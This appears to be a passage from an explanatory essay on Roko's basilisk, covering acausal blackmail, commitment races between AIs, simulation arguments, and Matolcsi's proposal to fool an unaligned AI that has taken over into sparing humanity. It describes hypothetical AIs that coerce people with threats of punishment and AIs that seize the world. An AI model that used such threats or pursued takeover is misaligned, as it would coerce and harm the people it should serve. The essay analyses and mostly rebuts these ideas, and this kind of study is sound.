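In Roko's post, the AI would punish people who had known about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. Roko thought it would single out those who had considered this argument, because they had the best chance of reproducing the AI's reasoning.

According to Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Roko meant his argument as a reason never to build such an AI. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring the developers a mob with pitchforks instead of donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. He wanted the developers to give the AI a goal that could not lead it to punish people in this way. Websites later described the basilisk as an argument for donating, but Bensinger points out that they never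 gave an example of anyone using it for that purpose.

### Alice and Bob

LessWrong's wiki restates the argument with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob, but she has his complete source code and is certain that he will exist. Bob's code makes him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Since Alice can read this in his code, she seems to have a reason to leave the money before Bob exists.

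If Bob follows CDT, the threat fails for the same reason that a CDT AI would keep Mira's reward, and Alice can see in his code that he won't punish her. But if Bob is updateless, or follows timeless decision theory (Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT), he can reason that Alice is in effect running his code in her head, so her prediction depends on the same computation as his decision. He might then decide to punish refusal, because Alice would predict that decision and comply.

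Bob gains from putting a threat in his code only if Alice would pay when she finds it. So the example doesn't establish that agents who cooperate with their copies must also give in to blackmail, and according to the wiki, nobody has formally shown this.

### What the threat is worth to the AI

Mira doesn't have the AI's code, but we can adapt the earlier model of rewards to her case. Suppose that her help is worth 100 to the AI and that punishing her costs it 10. She foresees punishment with probability *p* if the AI's policy is to punish people who refuse, and with probability *q* if it isn't. When she foresees punishment, she gives in with probability *c*. Otherwise she stays at home. A policy of punishing is then worth

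100*pc* − 10(1 − *pc*),

and a policy of never punishing is worth 100*qc*. As before, let *p* be 0.6 and *q* be 0.5.

| How often Mira gives in when she foresees punishment | Value of punishing | Value of never punishing |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 56 | 50 |
| Half the time | 23 | 25 |
| Never | −10 | 0 |

Punishing is the better policy only if she gives in more than 62.5% of the time. Her forecast also has to depend on what the AI will do, because the AI does best when people fear a punishment that it never carries out. If she always gives in when she foresees punishment, but foresees it 60% of the time whether or not the AI would punish, punishing is worth 56 to the AI and never punishing is worth 60.

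The model leaves out people who respond to a threat by fighting back. If ten people foresee the punishment, and six help while four work equally hard to stop the project, the threat gains the AI the net work of only two people. Roko himself concluded that nobody should build the AI.

It also assumes that the AI would give up little by punishing people, which is doubtful for the AI that Roko described. An AI that cares about human welfare would count its victims' suffering as a harm. Roko thought the good the AI did by arriving earlier could outweigh this harm, but the policy would have to work for the AI to arrive earlier. Yudkowsky denied that an AI with such a policy could be called friendly, because torture and blackmail go against common human values. In a statement quoted in RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, he put the probability of a friendly AI torturing people who hadn't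 helped it at about zero. He added that if he had expected this of a particular design, he would have built a different AI.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky first replied in 2010 with an angry comment under Roko's post. He wrote that people shouldn't think about an AI's blackmail in sufficient detail to give it a motive to carry out the threat, since it could have such a motive only if they did. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew enough to succeed, and he wasn't sure that he knew enough himself. He also recommended accepting all beneficial acausal trades and ignoring all attempts at acausal blackmail. He thought this policy was obviously right, though nobody had yet proved it within his decision theory. He added that people could leave any worthwhile acausal trades to a friendly AI.

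He gave a fuller answer on Reddit in 2014. He began with the CDT objection that punishment comes too late to help the AI. He didn't want to rely on it because he rejects CDT, and because most arguments for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma also weaken the objection.

Yudkowsky's main point was that nobody on Earth knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they were deliberately trying. Under his theory, even two agents who both want to cooperate need to know a great deal about each other. A blackmailer would much rather be believed and then do nothing, just as a player in the prisoner's dilemma would like the other to cooperate while she defects. The AI would have a reason to follow through only if its victim could tell a real threat from a bluff. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would work to acquire that ability, when its only effect would be to make the threat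 worth carrying out.

He mentioned other obstacles but would not describe them, in case somebody found a way around them, so nobody else can assess them. The argument from knowledge doesn't depend on them, and it fits the model, in which a threat is worthless to the AI whenever *p* equals *q*.

### Telling a trade from a threat

To accept trades and ignore threats, an agent has to be able to tell them apart. Roughly, a trade leaves both sides better off than they would otherwise have been, while a threat is an offer to make someone worse off unless she complies. Both definitions need a baseline, a view of what would have happened without the offer.

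Suppose Mira's AI will give 20 to everyone who helped and nothing to anyone else. Compared with a world without the AI, this is a trade, since helpers gain and nobody loses. But a benevolent AI might have given 20 to everybody, and compared with that, Mira's AI is threatening to withhold 20 from people who don't help. The payments are the same either way, yet under Yudkowsky's policy, Mira should accept the trade and ignore the threat.

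Torture is an easier case. It leaves Mira worse off than if nobody had built the AI or if somebody had built a benevolent one, so it is a threat on either baseline. The difficulty of choosing a baseline matters more in ordinary bargaining, where each side can sincerely believe the other is asking for too much.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

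These two standards can lead to quite different splits. Suppose that AI A and AI B could each gain up to 100 from a deal. A can gain the first 50 without reducing B's gain, but each further unit for A reduces B's gain by two. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, giving A 50 and B 100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 67 each. If A asks for 67 because it thinks equal fractions of their maximum gains are fair, and B uses the Nash solution, B will think A is demanding 17 more than it is due. Each is using a respectable definition of fairness, and neither is trying to bully the other.

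Yudkowsky has suggested a gentler way to refuse. Two people can share $10 if they agree on how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. The first thinks $5 each is fair, but the second demands $6. The first would accept with a probability slightly below five sixths, so that the second gets slightly less than $5 on average. The second then gains nothing by asking for more than $5, and an honest disagreement about fairness usually still ends in a deal. In the example of the two AIs, B would accept A's demand slightly less than 75% of the time. Each side still has to decide what is fair, but they don't have to agree on it. If B thought that A was due nothing, as a victim might think of a blackmailer, B would never accept.

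### Committing first

Even when both sides recognise a threat, the victim's refusal may not decide the outcome. Suppose helping would make Mira worse off by 5 and punishment would make her worse off by 1,000.

| | The AI punishes people who refuse | The AI never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Mira helps | Mira −5, AI +100 | Mira −5, AI +100 |
| Mira refuses | Mira −1,000, AI −10 | Mira 0, AI 0 |

If the AI is sure to punish refusal, Mira does better by helping. If Mira is sure to refuse, the AI does better by never punishing. Each would like its own policy to be already fixed, so that the other has to adapt.

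Kokotajlo calls this kind of contest a commitment race. His concern is agents that care only about the expected consequences of their acts and ignore how a situation arose. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when the victim might give in, and give in when credibly threatened. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing her steering wheel out of the window, unless the other driver has just done the same.

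Which agent commits "first" depends on what each knew about the other when committing, not on which commits earlier in time. If Mira works out the AI's policy and adapts to it, the AI has in effect committed first, even though it won't exist for twenty years. If the AI instead learns that people like Mira refuse, and chooses its policy accordingly, Mira has committed first.

An AI could anticipate her refusal and commit to punishing her anyway, hoping that she would foresee this and give in. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that rational agents ignore this "meta-blackmail" too. But if the AI ignores her commitment to refuse and she ignores its commitment to punish, they both get the worst outcome in the table. A victim who follows his advice has no guarantee that the blackmailer will give up.

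Still, throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it go. Mira can't see the AI commit itself, so she would behave the same way whether or not it had. But the AI may be able to learn from records how she and people like her respond to threats. Her refusal is therefore more likely to deter the AI than its commitment is to frighten her. Her refusal wouldn't deter an AI that commits without checking how people respond, but that AI would be using resources on a threat she can't detect.

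Two AIs that can read each other's code don't have this protection. Kokotajlo notes that an AI could bind itself by altering its code, which people can't do. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have made binding commitments. An agent benefits from thinking carefully before it commits, but it also benefits from committing before its rivals do, so it may settle on a policy while it still understands very little. He isn't certain this will be a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

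*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that an agent can resist acausal influence by not simulating the other agent before making its own commitment. This resembles Yudkowsky's advice not to think about blackmailers in detail. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

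### Could the threat still work on people?

Some forum users object to these answers, arguing that Mira only needs to understand the part of a superintelligence's mind that decides whether to punish her, and that Roko's argument may already describe that part. A simple bargain can be easy to predict, but an AI able to follow Roko's argument can also consider whether Mira could have detected a bluff. If she couldn't, it has no reason to carry out the threat.

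The AI might also lose so little by punishing that almost any dependence would justify it. If it lost 0.001 instead of 10 by punishing Mira, and she always gave in to a threat she foresaw, *p* would have to exceed *q* by only about four in a million. This is a serious objection, because nobody can measure differences that small. Soares's answer about rewards that take little to give applies here too, since the AI may be able to establish that she couldn't tell a punisher from a bluffer. Other powerful agents may also oppose any agent that uses torture as a bargaining tactic, so the AI would lose more by punishing. If the AI would still lose very little, it could probably reward Mira just as easily, which would give her a reason to help without giving her a reason to fight the project.

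Even a 0.1% chance of extreme suffering, which others argue is too much to ignore, is a reason to help build the AI only if helping makes that suffering less likely. Helping could make it more likely, by rewarding blackmail or by assisting an AI that turns out to be hostile anyway. Another possible AI could also punish people who gave in to the first. These possibilities need not cancel out exactly, as the earlier discussion of competing AIs showed. The fame of Roko's version on a forum made it stand out to one worried user, but that fame is poor evidence about which AI somebody will eventually build or what that AI will do.

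People who have already thought a great deal about the basilisk can still refuse to give in, though they sometimes fear it is too late to commit to refusing. In the model, the AI cares whether they give in, so they don't need to have vowed earlier to refuse. Months of worrying also give the AI no better reason to follow through on its threat if the worrier can't tell whether it would.

A threat could work if people deliberately built it into an AI. Developers could announce that their AI will punish anyone who refuses to fund it, and program it to do so. Their victims might reasonably be afraid, because they could inspect the program or see that the developers meant it. This would be ordinary extortion by living people, with the AI as their weapon, and others could respond by stopping the developers.

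### What the idea did to people

Roko reported in his post that one person at the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, had been so worried by the possibility that they had terrible nightmares. He later wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. Their distress was real, but it came from arguments they had read. In terms of the fixed-evidence test, those same arguments would have frightened them just as much whatever any AI eventually did.

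Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic from the forum for about five years. Many outsiders took this to mean he believed the argument. He later said he had thought Roko's version was obviously wrong but feared that some variant might work, and thought spreading the idea would benefit no one. He was also indignant that Roko, who thought the idea was dangerous to read, had put it on the public internet. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as calling the deletion "a huge mistake".

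The ban drew attention to the idea and stopped forum users from explaining publicly why they rejected it. It also left some frightened readers with nowhere to discuss it. The person who started RationalWiki's article said he did so because he kept getting emails from readers who knew the idea was silly but were still worried. He said the emails stopped after the article appeared.

A 2016 survey of people connected with the forum gives a rough idea of how common such worries were, though the respondents chose to take part and some may have been joking. Of the 1,469 who answered a question about Roko's argument, 5.1% thought it was correct, 23.1% thought it was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, and 71.8% thought it was wrong. About a fifth of respondents to another question had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, though more than half of those said they worried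 about everything. About 94% had never worried about it for longer than an hour at a stretch, but 13 people reported worrying for a month or more.

In 2025, the New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a group known as the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota had written about coming to believe that continuing to try to save the world would lead to being tortured until the end of the universe by a coalition of all unfriendly AIs. This is almost the reverse of Roko's threat, in which a benevolent AI punishes people for doing too little to save the world. The article also quoted Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, who blamed a wider belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everyone. LaSota's writing shows how frightening such ideas can become for someone who believes them, but not how much of the fear came from the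 basilisk and how much from that wider belief.

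## What if the future AI runs simulations of us?

Punishing Mira in 2046 can't change what she did in 2026, so CDT gives the AI no reason to do it. But suppose that in 2046 the AI runs detailed simulations of people deciding in 2026 whether to help build it, and punishes the simulated people who refuse. If Mira can't tell whether she is the original or one of these simulations, what seems to her like an evening in 2026 may be a simulation running in 2046. In that case, her refusal would come before her punishment and cause it, so CDT could give her a reason to help.

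Philosophers call her predicament self-locating uncertainty. She might know everything about the world except where in it she is. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines a villain on an impregnable moon base who is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force writes to him that it has made an exact duplicate of him, who sits in a replica of the base reading the same letter. The Force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should therefore surrender.

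### How many simulations would it take?

Suppose there is one original Mira and *N* simulations of her, and she treats each as equally likely to be her. Helping costs her 5 whichever she is. A simulated Mira who refuses loses 20, and the original loses nothing by refusing. The chance that she is a simulation is *N*/(*N* + 1), so she should help when

20*N*/(*N* + 1) > 5,

which means that *N*/(*N* + 1) must be greater than 0.25. One simulation is enough, because the chance is then 0.5 and refusing costs her 10 on average.

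But Mira doesn't know whether anybody will run such simulations. Let *r* be the chance that somebody will. If she simply multiplies by *r*, she should help when *r* × *N*/(*N* + 1) is greater than 0.25. If *r* is 0.4, two simulations are enough. If *r* is 0.2, she should refuse even if there would be a billion.

Whether she should simply multiply is disputed, and the dispute goes back to a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes the puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The question is how likely she should think heads is when she wakes. "Halfers" answer one half, because she always knew that she would wake up and has learned nothing new.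 "Thirders" answer one third, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

A halfer in Mira's position multiplies by *r*. A thirder compares the one original, who exists in any case, with the *rN* simulations she expects on average, and puts the chance that she is a simulation at *rN*/(*rN* + 1). This exceeds 0.25 whenever *rN* exceeds 1/3.

| Chance that anyone runs them | Number of simulations | Halfer's chance of being one | Thirder's chance of being one |
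|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 2 | 27% | 44% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 20% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |

Mira should help wherever the figure is above 25%. In the last two rows, the halfer stays at home and the thirder helps. A thirder is therefore vulnerable to any story about a large enough computer, because the number of simulations in the story can make up for its improbability.

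Armstrong thinks the right choice depends on how much the copies care about each other, and that probability is the wrong tool here. Mira's case illustrates this if she chooses one policy for every version of herself. If she wants the smallest total loss, she weighs *rN* punishments of 20 against a loss of 5 for each of *rN* + 1 people, and she should help when *rN* is greater than a third, just as a thirder would. If she wants the smallest average loss per person, she gets the halfer's answer. So if Mira can't decide between halving and thirding, she could instead ask whether a thousand simulated people suffering is much worse than one.

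Halfers have some reason to worry too. The forum post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* supposes that only one person in 10,000 in an ordinary universe ever wonders whether to help bring about such simulations, while nearly everyone does in a universe full of simulated people wondering about it. On this argument, someone who wonders about this should multiply her odds on the simulated universe by 10,000. But if she started at one in a billion, she ends up at about one in 100,000. The same argument favours any universe full of people thinking her exact thoughts, whether or not anyone punishes them, and the post's author admits that it may lead to solipsism.

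### Could the AI be a thought in Mira's head?

Self-locating uncertainty can also lead a CDT agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor works by simulating her, and she thinks she is as likely to be the simulation as the real agent. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the $1,000,000. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that one-boxing is then worth $499,500 more than two-boxing. This assumes that the simulated agent cares about money that only the real one will receive.

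Cooper and her co-authors suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction of her even when nobody runs a literal simulation, if the prediction is bound to match what she does. They also consider less reliable matches. In one example, a bank robber called Dorothea thinks that her twin, who will face the same choice twice, tends to act as she does. The twin runs no simulations, but the relation between their choices is mathematically the same as if, each time, the twin ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority five times in six and otherwise did the opposite. Counting those six imaginary simulations and herself, Dorothea should give herself only a one-in-seven chance of being the real Dorothea. This method of counting imaginary simulations can fail when a tiny change in the agent's probability of cooperating makes the other party's behaviour jump.

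If this is right, a CDT AI might have a reason to repay Mira after all. It could be unsure whether it is the real AI or only her forecast of it. Let *s* be the probability it gives to being the forecast. If it is the forecast, choosing to repay causes Mira to help, which is worth 100 by the AI's goals. If it is real, repaying sets those goals back by 10. It should repay when 100*s* > 10(1 − *s*), so *s* only has to be above 1/11.

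A finished AI with twenty years of records has excellent evidence that Mira isn't imagining it, because she couldn't imagine those records or what a superintelligence would conclude from them. But a superintelligence might be able to imagine an evening of Mira's life in full, so she has much more reason to wonder whether she is a simulation than the AI has to wonder whether it is one.

### What a materialist would have to grant

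For the threat to work on Mira, a simulation of her must have experiences. If it has none, she can conclude from having experiences tonight that she is the original. Many materialists believe that a mind is a kind of computation, and that running it on a chip would produce the same experiences. But a materialist can instead hold that experience depends on the chemistry of living brains, and that a simulated brain no more feels pain than a simulated storm makes anything wet. Even then, Mira would have to worry about an AI that grew physical duplicates of her, like the duplicate of Dr. Evil.

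The AI also needs enough information about the past. Mira sees the spines of the books on her shelf and a coffee stain on her desk, and probably nobody will ever record either. Even if traces of every small event survive, as Stradis argued, some are in light that left the Earth in 2026, which the AI can't catch up with. The usual reply is that the AI doesn't need the true details and could invent a programmer with a different shelf and a different stain, who would find her room just as convincing. But then Mira is no longer wondering which of several identical people she is. Elga's rule of equal credence covers only people in the same possible world whose experiences are indistinguishable, so it doesn't tell her how to count people who are merely similar.

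Even with perfect copies, someone can refuse to spread her credence evenly over them. Elga's argument for spreading it evenly concerns a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads.

1. In one version, only Al wakes up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, since somebody was going to wake up feeling like this anyway. He should still give heads 10%.
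2. In another version, both wake up. Let *a* be the probability that the man waking gives to being Al.
3. Suppose he then learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. He now knows just what the man in the first version knows, so he too should give heads 10%.
4. His probability for heads at that point is 0.1*a*/(0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)), which equals 10% only if *a* is one half.

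Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the first step. He distinguishes risk, as in roulette, where we have good reason to assign a particular probability, from uncertainty, where we don't. On waking, the man learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Since he has no good probability for being Al, he may no longer have one for heads. Weatherson compares him to Jane, whose neighbour Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. At first she can give each number one chance in six. Then she hears Mack celebrating a win, which tells her that the die landed on two only if horse two won. Since she knows nothing about the horses, she may no longer have a good probability for a two.

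On Weatherson's view, Mira might only be able to put her chance of being a simulation between, for example, 10% and 90%. Her expected loss from refusing would then be between 2 and 18, compared with 5 for helping, so she couldn't use the calculation to decide. Equal credence also doesn't work if there are infinitely many copies, because each one's share would have to be zero, yet the shares must add up to one.

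Elga is uneasy about where his rule leads. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each having his experiences and facing torture if it surrendered. The Force could answer with thousands, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga calls this a "brain race", and Mira could face one too. Suppose AI A simulates her *A* times and takes 20 from simulations that refuse, while AI B simulates her *B* times and takes 20 from those that help. Given the cost of helping, she should help only if *A* is more than about five thirds of *B*. With 1,000 simulations by A and 700 by B, she should stay at home.

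### Putting the AI in the simulation

The roles can be reversed once more, so that people run the simulations and the AI has to wonder where it is. Rolf Nelson suggested something like this on a mailing list in 2007. The most detailed version is by Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He proposes that if humanity succeeds in building a superintelligence that shares its goals, it should later spend a small part of its resources as follows:

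1. It runs many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI, good enough to fool an AI that is just able to take over the world.
2. When an AI takes over in a simulation, the simulators watch what it does. It passes if it leaves the people unharmed and rewrites itself so that it never will harm them. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real.
3. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe. One that fails gets, at best, a server to run on.

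Suppose that our own attempt fails, and an AI that wants only paperclips takes over the real world. If it spares humanity, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is a simulation. It should therefore spare us if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is greater than one in eleven. The reward would come after the AI spares us, so CDT is enough to justify the choice. Matolcsi doesn't regard the offer as a threat, because even an AI that refuses should end up glad that somebody created it.

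Sparing people might require the AI to give up more than one planet. If it delayed the AI's spread into space by a year, the expansion of the universe would carry whole galaxies out of the AI's reach. Matolcsi, drawing on an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts this loss at no more than one part in a hundred million of everything the AI could reach, and thinks enough people would be willing to give up that much. He concedes that an AI in a hurry might still kill a great many people while taking over.

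Nate Soares doubts that there would be enough survivors to make the trade. He reasons using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If our survival depended on 75 such events, each with even odds, roughly 4 × 10²² branches would be doomed for each one that survived. Even by offering everything they owned, the survivors could then hardly secure a single star for the doomed. Matolcsi answers that quantum chance affects who is born and who falls ill, so a few such events can change a great deal over some decades. Soares agrees that 75 events would very likely be enough starting from fifty years ago, but points out that survivors in a branch that split off so long ago would have far more doomed populations to rescue. Other AIs might also outbid the survivors by offering to build what this AI wants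 in return for something else.

Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, proposed a counter-move much like Dr. Evil's. To reassure its younger self, an AI that has won could run simulations in which young AIs do well by ignoring humanity. Matolcsi thinks humanity could outbid it, because some people would give much more than one planet to save the Earth and a paperclip maximiser wouldn't. Bushnaq also doubted that the number of simulations should matter, rather than the total amount humanity gives and its chance of winning. Matolcsi largely agrees if the AI maximises expected utility over all branches, but he would still run the simulations in case the first AI to take over follows something closer to CDT.

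An AI that can be swayed by this kind of argument may be swayed by anyone who uses it. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, a forum post from November 2024, imagines a question-answering AI, the Oracle, that comes to believe it is in a simulation whose makers want to influence its answers. A farmer objects that nobody would simulate his whole life for that. The Oracle agrees and tells him that he doesn't exist outside the one sentence it has just heard. The post attributes this error to the Oracle's habit of acting on probabilities without weighing how much is at stake in each case.

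*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) tries to answer Soares's objections by proposing simulations in which even mathematics and logic can't reveal evidence of the outside world. An AI that calculated that humans could never have won would have to wonder whether somebody had tampered with the calculation. But an AI that can't trust its own logic has little reason to accept the argument for sparing us.

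### Why would anyone run them?

The Philosophy Defense Force has an ordinary reason to duplicate Dr. Evil, because he reads its letter before he decides. An AI in 2046 can't write to the Mira of 2026, so a CDT AI has no more reason to simulate her than to punish her. It might simulate 2026 for historical research, but that wouldn't give it a reason to punish people for staying at home.

So although Mira's reason to help would be causal, the AI's reason to simulate her would not be. Running the simulations, like repaying her, would be the part of an updateless policy in which the AI gives something up. It would benefit the AI only if Mira's expectation of being in a simulation depended on whether the AI was going to run any.

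Matolcsi's survivors are in the same position. They have already survived, and giving planets to a simulated AI can't cause an AI in another branch to spare anyone. Matolcsi expects that his future self may see no point in giving up the planets, so he wants to commit now. Wei Dai replied that nothing anyone does today would bind people after such a transformation, any more than a child's vow to spend his adult fortune on comic books binds the adult. Matolcsi thinks an adult might well honour the vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his money. If the AI thinks the survivors have only an even chance of keeping their promise, a promise of ten planets is worth five to it, and it should spare us only if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is more than one in six.

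The simulator's reason could also be causal. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* suggests that an AI might run punishing simulations because it fears that it is in a simulation itself and that its own simulators will punish it if it doesn't. Those simulators might have the same fear. Even the ones at the top, whom nobody is simulating, couldn't be sure of that and might be just as afraid. The practice could therefore keep itself going, like the programmers' shared forecast of success, but it would never start among AIs that didn't expect it. Mira has no evidence about what the AIs of 2046 will expect.
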